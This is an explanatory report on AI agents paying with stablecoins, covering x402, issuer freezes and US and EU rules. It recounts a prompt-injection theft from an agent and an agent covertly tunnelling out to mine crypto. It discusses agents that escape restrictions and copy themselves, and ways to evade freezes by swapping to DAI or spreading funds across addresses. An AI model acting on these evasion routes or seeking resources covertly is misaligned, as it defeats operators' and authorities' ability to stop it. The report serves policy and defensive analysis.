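An agent can pay for human labour in much the same way. A freelancer can give the agent a wallet address and receive payment there, without either of them using a bank. The freelancer may worry that the agent won't pay. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) points out that a smart contract can remove this worry. The agent locks the money in the contract, which pays out automatically once it has confirmed that the conditions are met. This suits tasks with results that software can check.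 It would be much harder to write a contract that checks whether a logo is good or a phone call was polite.

In all these cases, the seller needs to cash out instead of the agent. A freelancer with rent to pay will probably take her tokens to an exchange, which will identify her but learn nothing about the agent. An investigator who finds her can still ask what she delivered and to whom. Her answer may help trace the agent if she posted a parcel to a street address, but a seller of data might know only that a wallet paid and a computer received a file. If she spends the tokens instead of exchanging them, there is no identity check at that stage either.

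### Weapons, copper and missing data

FATF is already worried about humans spending this way. Its clearest example is North Korea's 221 General Bureau, which the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group set up by several governments, considers the country's main arms dealer. Since at least 2023, the bureau has tried to use stablecoins to pay for goods prohibited by United Nations sanctions. North Korean entities have used USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin, in deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper for munitions. FATF says stablecoins are attractive because cash often has to be carried across a border. Iran has also begun to accept crypto as payment for weapons.

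These cases show that buyers and sellers can settle large deals for physical goods without using a bank, but ordinary sellers may not do the same. A copper trader who is already breaking sanctions has a strong reason to accept USDT, whereas a law-abiding wholesaler has suppliers and tax authorities who want dollars. North Korea still converts much of its stolen crypto into ordinary currency through informal brokers, so spending crypto directly evidently doesn't cover everything it needs.

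Nobody knows how common such purchases are. FATF admits that the data are thin, unsurprisingly, since a blockchain doesn't record what a transfer is for. The ledger might show that one address sent another 500 USDT, but this could be a purchase, a loan, or someone moving savings between their own wallets. FATF also cites an analysis by the European Systemic Risk Board, which doubts that stablecoins are used for payments on a large scale and attributes most of their growth to trading in other crypto.

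Anti-money-laundering rules largely don't cover transfers between self-held wallets, though some obligations, such as those under sanctions, still apply. A shop that takes USDC for its own goods isn't exchanging or keeping crypto for anyone else. US rules are similar. Allen and colleagues trace them to 2013 guidance in which FinCEN treated businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. They add that it is unclear whom enforcement would reach if no human directs an agent's transactions.

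### What an agent would have to earn

Suppose an agent rents a processor for $2 an hour and sells answers to other agents for 31 cents each. The processor costs $48 a day, so the agent has to sell about 155 answers a day to pay for it, or about one every nine minutes. Both prices are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If the agent also has to spend 10 cents on data for each answer, it needs 229 sales a day. If instead it has no data costs but can charge only 5 cents, which Coinbase gives as an example of a limit on a single payment, it needs 960.

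A price of 31 cents is roughly in line with the average x402 payment, which is about 26 cents based on Hodge's totals and about 32 cents based on those of Ling and colleagues. But a few large payments can raise an average considerably, and most of the agent payments in Keyrock's analysis were smaller.

Finding customers looks like the bigger problem. Our imaginary processor would cost $13,440 over 280 days. Over the same length of time, Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 in x402 payments on one blockchain to a named service, which would have paid for 14 such processors. Their upper limit for independent trade, $20.3 million, would have paid for about 1,500. These figures overstate what agents could have earned, because many of the sellers were presumably ordinary companies and the totals are revenue before costs. Honest sales of this kind could have supported some self-funding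 agents, but not a large population.

An agent could also make money in less steady ways. Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an agent that received a wallet containing a joke token called GOAT and promoted it until the holding was worth over $1 million. That amount would rent the $2-an-hour processor for 57 years, but selling so much of a joke token might have brought in far less, since large sales tend to push the price down.

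The agent may not need to rent a whole processor, either. Coinbase's documentation also covers Venice, a company that sells AI inference for USDC, running a model on request and charging for the use. An agent that buys inference this way needs only a small server to store its files and send requests. Its costs fall when business is slow, which makes it much easier to sustain than an agent that pays $48 a day for a processor even when it has no customers.

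### Three incidents and an argument about new harms

Marino and Juels argue that access to crypto creates kinds of harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. They base this on three properties of blockchains, which they call sovereignty, immutability and pseudonymity. Sovereignty means that blockchains have no central point of control. Ordinary money usually passes through a bank, which can halt a payment or freeze an account, but the designers of blockchains deliberately left out any such control. Immutability means that nobody can normally reverse a transaction or delete a smart contract, and pseudonymity means that the ledger shows addresses instead of names.

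Humans have exploited all of this for years. Marino and Juels think agents make the problem worse because they can operate in huge numbers, make mistakes, and pursue goals that nobody intended. Someone trying to stop a harmful agent may be unable to block its payments or find where it is running. Pseudonymity can also hide that an agent is responsible, so researchers may struggle to estimate how much harm agents cause.

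In the main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme and puts it on a blockchain. Investigators could find it very difficult to trace the scheme back to the agent. The contract stays on the blockchain even if the agent stops running, and it can keep taking money from new victims.

Marino and Juels open with three real incidents, which they take as early evidence:

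- An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip somebody $100 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and sent tokens worth $450,000.
- An attacker used a command injection attack, which slips malicious instructions into what a system will obey, to make an agent called AIxbt send $100,000 worth of ETH, Ethereum's currency.
- Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine crypto, which means using computing power to earn new coins. Nobody had told it to.

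Marino and Juels write that Lobstar Wilde's mistake raised the price of SOL by 32%, which is hard to believe because $450,000 is a tiny amount for a currency worth tens of billions of dollars. The 32% figure may belong to a much smaller token.

The first two incidents mainly show that the sender can't reverse a crypto payment. A bank can sometimes recall a mistaken or fraudulent payment, but these agents' operators had to hope that the recipient would return the money. A fairly simple safeguard, a limit of a few hundred dollars per payment enforced outside the agent, would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer and made the attack on AIxbt much less profitable.

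The Alibaba case is more worrying because the agent seems to have sought resources on its own initiative. Mining also gives an agent income without customers. But the agent was using computing power that its developers controlled, and they noticed. As Marino and Juels describe the three incidents, no agent kept running after its operator had tried to stop it.

Marino and Juels acknowledge several limits to their argument. Exchanges can undo both sovereignty and pseudonymity when someone converts crypto into ordinary money, investigators can learn a lot from a public ledger, a blockchain's participants have occasionally rolled back transactions, and stablecoin issuers can block addresses. The last limit matters a lot in agent economies, where nearly all payments are in USDC, because Circle can freeze an agent's USDC, while no company can freeze ETH that the agent holds itself.

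They also consider the objection that these are familiar crypto crimes committed by agents instead of people. They answer that the new harms arise only when blockchains are combined with agents' scale and unreliability. This is persuasive for the abandoned pyramid scheme, which might exist in thousands of versions if thousands of agents had the same idea, but less so for the stolen $100,000, which looks much like any other crypto theft.

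Marino and Juels want researchers to explore remedies such as wallets that require a human's signature as well as the agent's, and smart contracts with a built-in off switch. Both would work well for operators who choose to use them, but an agent that generates its own key can leave them out. For this reason, Marino and Juels also want developers to test before release whether agents can start using crypto without having been given access to it.

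### Automation without autonomy

Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. In their terms, an agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on its own perception and learning, and "execution autonomy" if it can withstand tampering and shutdown. A wallet doesn't make a model more intelligent or stop an administrator from turning off the server. It only lets the agent pay without waiting for human approval, which they call automation. They note that conventional financial systems can provide this too. Agents already make payments this way through business accounts.

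Ari Juels co-edited this survey and co-wrote the paper on new harms, so the two works are less opposed than they appear. The survey corrects a marketing claim about what wallets do today, but a separate section covers "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may have crypto wallets among their tools. Someone might release such an agent on purpose, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself.

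The point about servers is correct and, for most agents, decisive, because an operator who runs an agent on a company laptop or a rented server can turn it off, whatever is in its wallet.

An agent with a wallet can keep paying for its server after its operator disappears or loses control. The hosting company can still turn the server off, but it has no obvious reason to while the bills are paid on time. Someone would have to tell the company that there was a problem and show which customer was responsible. This is difficult because wallets are pseudonymous, and a victim might know only the address that took the money. Turning off the server also doesn't stop smart contracts that the agent has already deployed.

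Spreading an agent across many machines would weaken the objection further. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a framework for building crypto agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network made up of trusted execution environments. It lets developers run agents on the network's machines instead of their own. The owner of one machine can presumably unplug it, but the agent may keep running if other machines can take over. Allen and colleagues say that how to detect and shut down agents in such a setting is an open research problem.

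### Whether sellers of computing know their customers

If a paying agent's host is the only party that can reliably stop it, it matters a lot whether companies that sell computing know who their customers are. These companies have less reason to find out than banks do, because selling server time for tokens isn't a financial service and the KYC duties that FATF wants for exchanges don't apply to it.

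Many hosting companies get some identification indirectly, through card payments. A bank has checked the identity of the person behind the card, so the police can trace a payment to a name even if the hosting company never sees a passport. A stablecoin payment from a self-held wallet lacks this link, and the seller learns only what it asks for at sign-up.

Tests of AI agents suggest that some providers' identity checks are an obstacle. Allen and colleagues note that the models in the early RepliBench tests could start servers at cloud providers but struggled with identity verification. This evidence is indirect because it reflects how a test was designed, not what actual companies require.

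In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Such a rule would treat large cloud companies a little like banks. It would be harder to apply to the decentralised markets that Allen and colleagues describe, where people rent out their own processors to strangers, often more cheaply than a cloud company would. These markets are poorly suited to training a large model, because the machines communicate over the ordinary internet, which is too slow. But a self-funding agent would need only to run a finished model, which is a much smaller job.

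Marino and Juels expect that some sellers in such markets will sell to harmful agents in good faith, without realising that the buyer is an agent. A seller who offers computing through a smart contract might never check who is buying. The contract grants access once it confirms payment, which an agent can make as easily as a person can.

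## What stablecoin issuers can see and stop

An agent that holds its own keys can send USDC without any company's permission, but Circle, which issues USDC, can stop those tokens from moving. Most large stablecoin issuers have this power over all their tokens in circulation, whoever holds them. They can therefore freeze an agent's tokens without knowing who runs the agent, or even that the holder is an agent.

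### One dollar from issue to redemption

Suppose an exchange wires one dollar to an issuer, whose smart contract creates a token and credits it to the exchange. The exchange sells the token to a consultant, who sends it to a wallet that her agent controls. The agent pays it to a second agent for data. The second agent's operator sells the token at another exchange, which returns it to the issuer. The issuer destroys the token and wires back a dollar.

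The first and last of these steps make up the primary market, where the issuer sells tokens to customers and redeems them. Everything in between is the secondary market. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Treasury's financial crime and sanctions offices, says that many issuers deal directly with only a few large companies, often exchanges. Individuals usually cash out through an exchange, although issuers may serve more of them directly in future.

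| Step | Who has identified the holder | What the issuer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The first exchange buys a new token | The issuer | A named company |
| The consultant buys it from the exchange | The exchange | Usually nothing |
| She withdraws it to her agent's wallet | The exchange, which knows the consultant | Two addresses |
| Her agent pays the second agent | Nobody | Two addresses |
| The second operator sells it at another exchange | The second exchange | Two addresses |
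| The second exchange redeems it | The issuer | A named company |

The issuer usually sees nothing at the second step because exchanges mostly record trades between their own customers in internal ledgers instead of on the blockchain. The issuer deals with a named company at each end and never learns the name of either operator.

Investigators can ask the two exchanges for their records. FATF expects an exchange to collect details of both sender and recipient when a customer withdraws tokens to a self-held wallet, so the consultant's exchange should have a record of who she said owned the wallet. But if her agent passes the tokens through several more self-held wallets, the exchange has little chance of tracing them.

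The second operator can also avoid the exchange by selling stablecoins to informal brokers or on peer-to-peer platforms for cash or bank transfers, sometimes without showing identification. FATF calls this a critical loophole, because the seller gets dollars without redeeming the stablecoins. The issuer identifies only whoever eventually redeems them.

A stablecoin issuer can watch every transfer of its token on a public blockchain, while a bank can watch only its own customers' accounts. FATF reports that issuers in France use tracing software to follow later holders as well as their own customers. The software checks whether an address or any of its counterparties has dealt with flagged addresses. An agent that takes thousands of small payments from strangers could easily become linked to a flagged address this way without doing anything wrong.

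### Controls written into the token

Because a stablecoin's smart contract carries out every transfer, the issuer can write conditions into it. A contract with every control that FATF describes would handle a transfer roughly like this:

1. If the sender or the recipient is on the deny-list, reject the transfer.
2. If the token has an allow-list and either address is missing from it, reject the transfer.
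3. If the amount exceeds the limit for one transfer or one day, reject the transfer.
4. Otherwise, lower the sender's balance and raise the recipient's.

Most issuers that use lists use only a deny-list. If Circle puts an agent's address on its USDC deny-list, the agent can still sign a valid transfer, but the contract will reject it. FATF calls this freezing, because it immobilises the whole address. Blocking stops only a particular transaction, such as a payment to a sanctioned company, and leaves the sender free to pay others.

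Some issuers can also burn tokens, which removes them from the wallet and from circulation. The issuer may then issue the same number to a different wallet, sometimes under a court order, to repay victims of a crime. The original transfer stays on the ledger. Nobody could repay AIxbt's operator this way, because the attacker took ETH, which has no issuer.

A freeze applies to one issuer's tokens at one address. The agent can still spend any ETH it holds there, and it can create another address to receive its next payment. A deny-list therefore blocks tokens the agent already holds more reliably than it blocks later payments. But an agent that sells to the public has to give customers its new address, and investigators can see it too.

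Transaction limits have a similar weakness. If each address can send $1,000 a day, an agent with 500 addresses can send $500,000 a day. Limits work better alongside an allow-list, because the agent can't add addresses to the list by itself. FATF suggests limits could also make an allow-list more inclusive, presumably by letting people with less documentation use small amounts.

Issuers usually add an address to the deny-list after law enforcement contacts them or a government puts the address on a sanctions list. In June 2025 the US Justice Department filed a complaint seeking the forfeiture of more than $225.3 million in USDT, which it alleged was part of a network laundering the proceeds of investment fraud through hundreds of thousands of transactions. In February 2026 federal prosecutors in North Carolina announced a $61 million seizure in a similar investigation.

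These court cases don't show how many freezes there have been, but firms' reports to OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, give some idea of the wider activity. From January 2015 to November 2025, OFAC received about 5,800 reports of blocked property and 3,000 of rejected transactions that mentioned a specific stablecoin. Exchanges and other US firms also have to file these reports, so only some came from issuers.

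### Allow-lists and the objection to them

An allow-list requires an address to be approved before it can use the token, whereas a deny-list lets any address use it until it is blocked. FATF gives the example of a Swiss financial institution, which it calls X AG, that plans to issue a Swiss franc stablecoin through a subsidiary. Only wallets on an allow-list will be able to send or receive the token.

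Users can keep their own keys under the Swiss plan. A bank or crypto service provider will identify the holder of a self-held wallet, and the smart contract's list will then update automatically. Foreign banks can do the check if their rules are similar to Switzerland's. Banks and service providers will themselves list the wallets they keep for customers.

An operator could presumably have a wallet listed in their own name and give the agent the key, but an agent with no identified operator couldn't receive any tokens. Of the controls an issuer can put in a token, this listing requirement is the closest to a bank's identity check. It would apply to every payment between agents as well as to cashing out.

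It would also share the bank check's main weakness, which is that a hired accomplice could get a wallet listed and hand over the key. The issuer can repeat the check periodically and remove wallets that fail, but the accomplice can pass it again.

An allow-list would slow honest trade too. Two agents that have never met can now trade immediately, but under the Swiss plan both wallets would need approval first. A seller with customers in many countries might find that few of them had got approval, and the token would not be very useful as money if so few people could accept it.

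The main objection to allow-lists is privacy. FATF acknowledges that an allow-list may drive people who don't want to be identified out of the stablecoin system. Coin Center, a US group that campaigns for the freedom to use crypto, argues more broadly that regulators shouldn't push issuers to build databases linking identity records to permanent public transaction histories. It was responding to the Treasury's proposal rather than to allow-lists, but an allow-list needs the same kind of records.

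Banks already hold identity records, but a thief who steals a bank's customer list can't use it to look up what the customers bought, because their transactions are private. If the list also gives each customer's blockchain address, the thief can look up every payment from that address, including payments made after the theft. Coin Center warns that databases linking identities to addresses would attract hackers and foreign intelligence services and could serve "future political abuse".

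I see no easy way around this in the Swiss plan, although spreading the checks across several banks may keep a single theft from exposing everyone.

### A race between the freeze and the exit

A freeze works only while the stolen tokens are still at the frozen address. If a thief has already swapped stolen USDC for ETH, Circle can still freeze the thief's address, but it won't catch any of the stolen money. If stolen funds stay in freezable form for an average time t, and the freeze comes after a delay D, then the freeze catches a share e^(-D/t) of the money, where e is about 2.718.

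If t is 24 hours, a freeze after 2 hours catches 92% of the money, and a freeze after 72 hours catches 5%. The table shows how much the share caught depends on t, which is assumed here rather than measured.

| Average time in freezable form | Freeze after 2 hours | Freeze after 24 hours | Freeze after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 24 hours | 92% | 37% | 5% |
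| 7 days | 99% | 87% | 65% |

To catch at least half the money, the issuer has to freeze funds within about 69% of the average time. That is nearly 17 hours if the average is a day, but only 42 minutes if it is an hour.

The delay starts when the thief takes the money, so it includes the time for the victim to notice and report the theft and for investigators to trace the funds and get an order. The issuer controls only how long it takes to respond after that. If the earlier steps take 70 hours, cutting the issuer's response from two hours to one raises the share caught from 5.0% to 5.2%.

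The formula assumes that each token is equally likely to leave in any hour, however long it has stayed. It also assumes that investigators can follow the tokens from wallet to wallet, that the issuer freezes every address at once, and that tokens don't return once they leave. If the thief moves everything together, 92% is the chance of catching all of it, not the share caught.

The formula may fit large thefts badly, because converting a lot of money takes time. A thief with $10 million who can convert only $1 million a day will have $7 million left after 72 hours. The average token in this example stays unconverted for five days, so the formula would give only $5.5 million.

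Money that has left stablecoins also sometimes returns to them. North Korean launderers often move stolen crypto through other tokens and then convert it into stablecoins, typically USDT, because the informal brokers who pay out cash usually demand them. This gives the issuer another chance to freeze the money just before it leaves crypto, if investigators have traced it that far.

An operator's monitoring software could detect an unauthorised payment within seconds, but a thieving agent could just as quickly swap the stolen tokens for an asset the issuer can't freeze. This speed probably helps the thief more, because a swap needs nobody's approval, while a freeze normally has to wait for a person at the issuer and often for a public authority.

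### Copies and tokens that nobody can freeze

An issuer controls its own smart contract, but copies of its tokens can circulate under contracts that others control. For example, a service can move USDC to a blockchain that Circle doesn't serve by locking the original tokens in a contract and creating matching "wrapped" tokens on the other chain. FATF warns that wrapped copies may weaken an issuer's ability to freeze funds.

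The issuer may still be able to freeze the locked originals, but these back everyone's copies. If a thief holds $50,000 of copies backed by a $10 million pool, freezing the pool would stop the thief but trap the other holders' $9.95 million. The organisation that runs the wrapping service might be able to freeze the thief's copies alone, if it built that function and is willing to use it.

Companies in two jurisdictions sometimes issue the same stablecoin, and nobody can tell one company's tokens from the other's. FATF calls this a multi-issuance scheme. A court that wants a wallet frozen may first have to work out which company is responsible and which country's rules apply.

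Other stablecoins have no freeze function. The best known is DAI, which is backed by crypto and aims to stay at one dollar. In mid-2025, USDT freezes hit addresses linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and FATF warns that this may encourage sanctioned Iranian entities to move to DAI. The warning is not evidence that they have done so.

In October 2025, tokens backed by ordinary currencies made up 95% of the stablecoin market by value, and crypto-backed tokens such as DAI accounted for about 3% of stablecoin activity. Most sellers to agents want USDC, so an agent that kept its savings in DAI would still need USDC to pay them.

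An agent might not need to hold USDC for long, though. It could swap each payment into DAI on arrival and swap back just before buying something. Circle would then have only moments to freeze the money, although the agent would pay a fee on each swap. Freezing is therefore likely to work best against agents that are careless or not designed to avoid it.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal framework for dollar stablecoins used in payments. It takes effect on 18 January 2027. "Permitted" issuers under the act must be companies formed in the United States with federal or state approval, and they must follow the same federal laws on money laundering and sanctions as other US financial institutions.

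Permitted issuers must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. They must also be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law. An issuer can issue tokens only if it obeys orders from federal agencies or courts to seize, freeze, burn or stop the transfer of tokens, and has the technology to do so. A company whose token had no freeze function couldn't meet this condition.

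The Act also bars exchanges and similar firms from offering a payment stablecoin to people in the United States unless it comes from a permitted issuer or a qualifying foreign issuer. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the Treasury proposed in August to extend liability under the Act to exchanges, which raised new compliance questions for foreign-issued tokens. It isn't yet settled which tokens count as payment stablecoins, so it's unclear how the Act treats tokens like DAI.

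FinCEN and OFAC issued their joint proposal on 8 April 2026, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Reactions to it can give readers opposite impressions of what issuers would have to do about secondary trading. CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, welcomes a requirement to stop impermissible transactions "including on the secondary market", while Coin Center warns against turning issuers into "private surveillance deputies".

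The proposal treats monitoring transactions separately from stopping them. Issuers would not have to monitor the secondary market as part of their anti-money-laundering programmes, or file suspicious activity reports on transactions there. FinCEN's preliminary view is that the burden of such reports could outweigh the benefits. Issuers would still have to understand the risks posed by their direct customers and by the blockchains their tokens run on.

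The duties to block illegal transactions and obey lawful orders would apply in both markets. An issuer ordered to freeze an agent's wallet would have to comply, even if it had never dealt with the agent or its operator.

Sanctions complicate this division. FinCEN and OFAC say that a US issuer provides a prohibited service if it lets a sanctioned person use its smart contract to trade on the secondary market. The issuer must block that person's tokens and report the blocked tokens within ten business days. Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can penalise an issuer that didn't know, and had no reason to know, who was behind an address.

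An issuer therefore has a strong reason to watch the secondary market for sanctioned people, even though the proposal doesn't require general monitoring. OFAC does look more favourably on a company with an effective compliance programme when it decides on a penalty. FinCEN would be more lenient about the rest of an issuer's programme. FinCEN (2026) says it would take major supervisory action only for a significant or systemic failure to maintain that part.

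None of this gives an issuer a clear reason to freeze an agent's tokens just because nobody knows who runs it. Being unidentified doesn't put an agent on a sanctions list, and paying for a server with USDC isn't a crime. Somebody would first have to connect the agent's wallet to an offence or a sanctioned person. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, asked the agencies to explain when they expect issuers to freeze tokens in the secondary market without a lawful order or a link to sanctions.

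The law firm Covington (2026), which counts nearly ninety comments on the April proposal, describes a range of views on how far an issuer's duties should extend in the secondary market, where the issuer isn't a party to the transaction.

### The dispute over customer identification

The April proposal left customer identification to a separate rule, which FinCEN and the federal banking regulators proposed on 18 June 2026. The rule would require issuers to identify only their direct customers. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that the agencies provisionally rejected a "global" duty to check everyone who holds the token because they considered it unfeasible.

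The Blockchain Association (2026), which represents crypto companies, strongly supported this limit. It also liked the proposed definition of an account, which depends on a "formal relationship" between issuer and customer. The Block's *Blockchain Association backs Treasury's proposed GENIUS Act rules for stablecoin issuers* (2026) explains that everyday transfers between individuals would fall outside an issuer's identification duties. There is a good practical reason for this, since an issuer that sees only two addresses has no one to ask for identification.

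The American Bankers Association thinks the proposal must go further to reflect how stablecoin issuers do business (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). It pointed out that banks must run formal identification programmes while many crypto firms need not (American Bankers Association, 2026). Banks compete with stablecoins for customers' money, so they gain if the rules make stablecoins less convenient. But they are right that a token's holder usually deals with an exchange or wallet company rather than the issuer.

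Two other banking groups, the Clearing House Association and the Bank Policy Institute, broadly supported the proposal. The Clearing House's *Joint Comment Letter on Customer Identification Program Requirements for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) asks regulators to clarify the identification duties of secondary-market intermediaries and what should happen when a holder redeems tokens directly with the issuer.

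Suppose an agent pays a freelancer 1,000 tokens, and she asks the issuer to redeem them instead of selling them on an exchange. The issuer doesn't know her, but PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) notes that direct redemption can create a new customer relationship. If it does, the issuer has to identify her, and regulators have to decide whether she gets her dollars before or after the identity check.

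The Blockchain Association and the banks disagree less than they seem to. Regulators could leave issuers responsible for their direct customers, as the Association wants, and require exchanges and wallet companies to identify their own customers more formally, as the banks want. An agent that pays from one self-held wallet to another would still be unidentified.

*Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026) reports that in October the US regulator FinCEN also formally dropped a 2020 proposal on self-held wallets, citing the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda.

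### Final rules in the United States and Europe

Only some of the American rules are final. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main rule in October 2026. The rule covers reserves, redemption, custody and risk management, and takes effect with the GENIUS Act in January. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury.

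The April and June proposals, which matter more for identifying and stopping agents, still appear unfinished in early December 2026. Comments on the customer identification proposal closed only on 21 August. The April proposal would also give issuers time to prepare. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) notes that the final rule would take effect 12 months after its release, so even a rule released this month would not apply until December 2027.

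FinCEN already treats stablecoin issuers as money transmitters, which must run anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious activity. US issuers must also obey sanctions law.

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) divides stablecoins into two classes. An e-money token tracks the value of a single official currency, as USDC tracks the dollar. Only banks and authorised e-money institutions can issue one, and both have anti-money-laundering duties. An asset-referenced token tracks something else, such as a basket of currencies. A firm doesn't take on those duties just by issuing one, but firms that exchange it or hold it for customers do.

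MiCA also lets authorities block an asset-referenced token before it is issued, by refusing to authorise an issuer whose business model creates a serious risk of money laundering. One possible sign of that risk is that no firm with identification duties would take part in offering the token. Authorities could therefore refuse an issuer that plans to sell tokens directly to anonymous agents.

Japan puts duties on both issuers and intermediaries. Issuers must identify customers when they issue and redeem tokens, and take measures such as restricting transfers linked to suspected crime. Japan is also considering rules for the apps people use to reach decentralised exchanges, where someone holding a stablecoin that the issuer can freeze can swap it for a token that nobody can freeze.

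## How agent payment protocols work and where identity enters

An agent paying in USDC has to find out the price and where to send the money, and the seller has to match each payment to a request. Payment protocols standardise the messages they exchange to do this. Coinbase introduced x402, the protocol agents use most, in May 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a person has authorised an agent to buy. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and Tempo Labs, lets a seller take several kinds of payment through one set of messages. Visa and Mastercard instead offer tokens that let an agent pay with a person's existing card.

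### An x402 payment, message by message

Web servers answer requests with numbered status codes, such as 404 for a missing page. x402 is a standard for using code 402, "Payment Required". The code dates from 1997, but Spark's *x402* notes that it went nearly three decades without a standard that made it usable.

Suppose an agent wants some market data that costs one cent. According to x402's *Facilitator* and the x402 specification, the purchase goes through these steps:

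1. The agent requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a list of payment options. Each option gives a blockchain, a token, an amount, the seller's address and a time limit.
3. The agent picks an option and signs an authorisation to move one cent from its address to the seller's. The authorisation has a start time, an end time and a random number that prevents anyone from using it for a second transfer.
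4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server checks the authorisation, or sends it to another service to check.
6. If the authorisation is valid, the server prepares the data.
7. The server, or the other service, submits the authorisation to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
8. The server delivers the data with a receipt, which contains the blockchain's reference number for the transaction and can include the payer's address.

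In the specification's example, the authorisation lasts 65 seconds. Step 5 checks six things: the signature matches the payer's address, the payer has enough tokens, the amount covers the price, the authorisation is in date, its details match the seller's offer, and a trial run of the transfer succeeds. An anonymous agent can pass all six checks because none requires the payer's legal identity.

The buyer and seller appear in these messages only as wallet addresses. x402 also works with systems for signing in with a wallet, which a seller can use to give some customers a discount. Signing in shows that the buyer controls a particular wallet, but not who the buyer is. A seller could also use the messages' optional extensions to ask for an agent's credentials, but x402 doesn't require any.

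If the agent pays from an account at an exchange, the exchange knows the operator's name. x402 doesn't pass the name on, so the seller can't distinguish this payment from one sent from a wallet that a program created a minute ago.

### Facilitators and screening

A facilitator is a service that can take over steps 5 and 7. It verifies and settles payments so that the seller doesn't have to run blockchain software. It also pays the network fee, according to Coinbase's *Facilitator*. Coinbase charges sellers a tenth of a cent per blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 each month.

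The facilitator never holds the money, and it can't change the amount or the recipient because the agent's signature covers both. It can decline to submit the payment, though, and some facilitators check addresses before deciding whether to submit it.

Coinbase screens each payment and declines those that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. Heurist's *The Payment Layer for AI* says the service will block sanctioned addresses, although sellers can use it without even an access key. A smaller provider, Arkhia, also advertises sanctions screening on every transaction. Another, xpay, compares itself with Coinbase and lists its lack of screening as a disadvantage and its lack of sign-up as an advantage.

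The table gives transaction figures from *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which took them from the public tracker x402scan. The averages are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Facilitator | Payments | Value | Average payment | Screens addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | 77.2 million | $26.9 million | 35 cents | Yes, for sanctions and other risks |
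| PayAI | 33.0 million | $4.6 million | 14 cents | Unclear |
| Dexter | 24.1 million | $4.6 million | 19 cents | Unclear |
| Daydreams | 11.8 million | $2.8 million | 23 cents | Unclear |
| Heurist | 8.0 million | $30,000 | 0.4 cents | Yes, for sanctions |

Coinbase and Heurist handled about 54% of the payments and about 65% of the value across the full list of 15 facilitators. The share that passes through screening may have fallen since then. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a different tracker, which put Coinbase's share at 32.7% in May 2026.

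Screening reveals little when an agent uses a new wallet. It also has to be continuous, because a seller's status can change between the day a company approves it and the day the company's agent pays it, as Range, which sells screening software, points out.

The operator can add a check at the paying end. Privy, a wallet provider, can enforce a list of barred addresses before a wallet pays, but only for wallets to which the developer has attached the rule, so an operator who wants to avoid the check can leave it off.

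Sellers can also verify and settle x402 payments on their own servers, without a facilitator. Fireblocks, a crypto custody company, publishes software for running one's own facilitator. In *How We Replaced Our x402 Payment Facilitator in a Single Afternoon*, an anonymous developer describes doing this after Coinbase rejected their identity documents three times. Coinbase wanted the documents for billing, so it was checking the seller rather than the paying agents.

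A facilitator's refusal therefore means only that this facilitator won't submit the payment. If the seller settles its own payments, the only other company that can stop one is usually the stablecoin issuer, or the wallet provider if there is one.

US law may discourage facilitators from screening. A money transmitter needs state licences and federal registration, and a company's status depends on whether it receives other people's money or has meaningful control over where it goes. In *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an analysis for the law firm Fenwick, Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues think that a tool which only carries out payments the user has authorised is more likely to escape this status. A platform that can pause payments under its own risk rules may face closer scrutiny, even if the rules exist to prevent fraud. They are discussing agent platforms in general, but by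 the same reasoning a facilitator that screens might look more like a money transmitter than one that submits everything. It is unclear whether regulators would agree.

### What an x402 record can prove

An x402 payment leaves a permanent entry on a public ledger, but three security studies from 2026 found that the entry is weaker evidence for investigators than it seems.

Ling, Chen and colleagues examined the x402 specification, the official software kits that developers use to add x402 to a server, and one live service. They found that the agent's signature covers the amount and the recipient but not what the agent is buying. The web address of the data is sent with the payment but isn't signed, so each server's software has to check that the address matches the payment. Several of the official kits didn't do this properly. A signed authorisation for one cent is therefore good evidence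 that the holder of a key agreed to pay that seller one cent, but not of what the payment was for.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, tested whether payment and delivery match. They made over 25,000 payment requests in 48 test configurations, audited three software kits, and checked their results on four live services. They found both unpaid deliveries and payments that brought no delivery. In one live case, a single payment unlocked content 248 times. In another test, the buyer paid but the server asked for payment again. When servers delivered before the blockchain had finalised the payment, up to 5.18% of deliveries in the tests went unpaid, even with honest facilitators.

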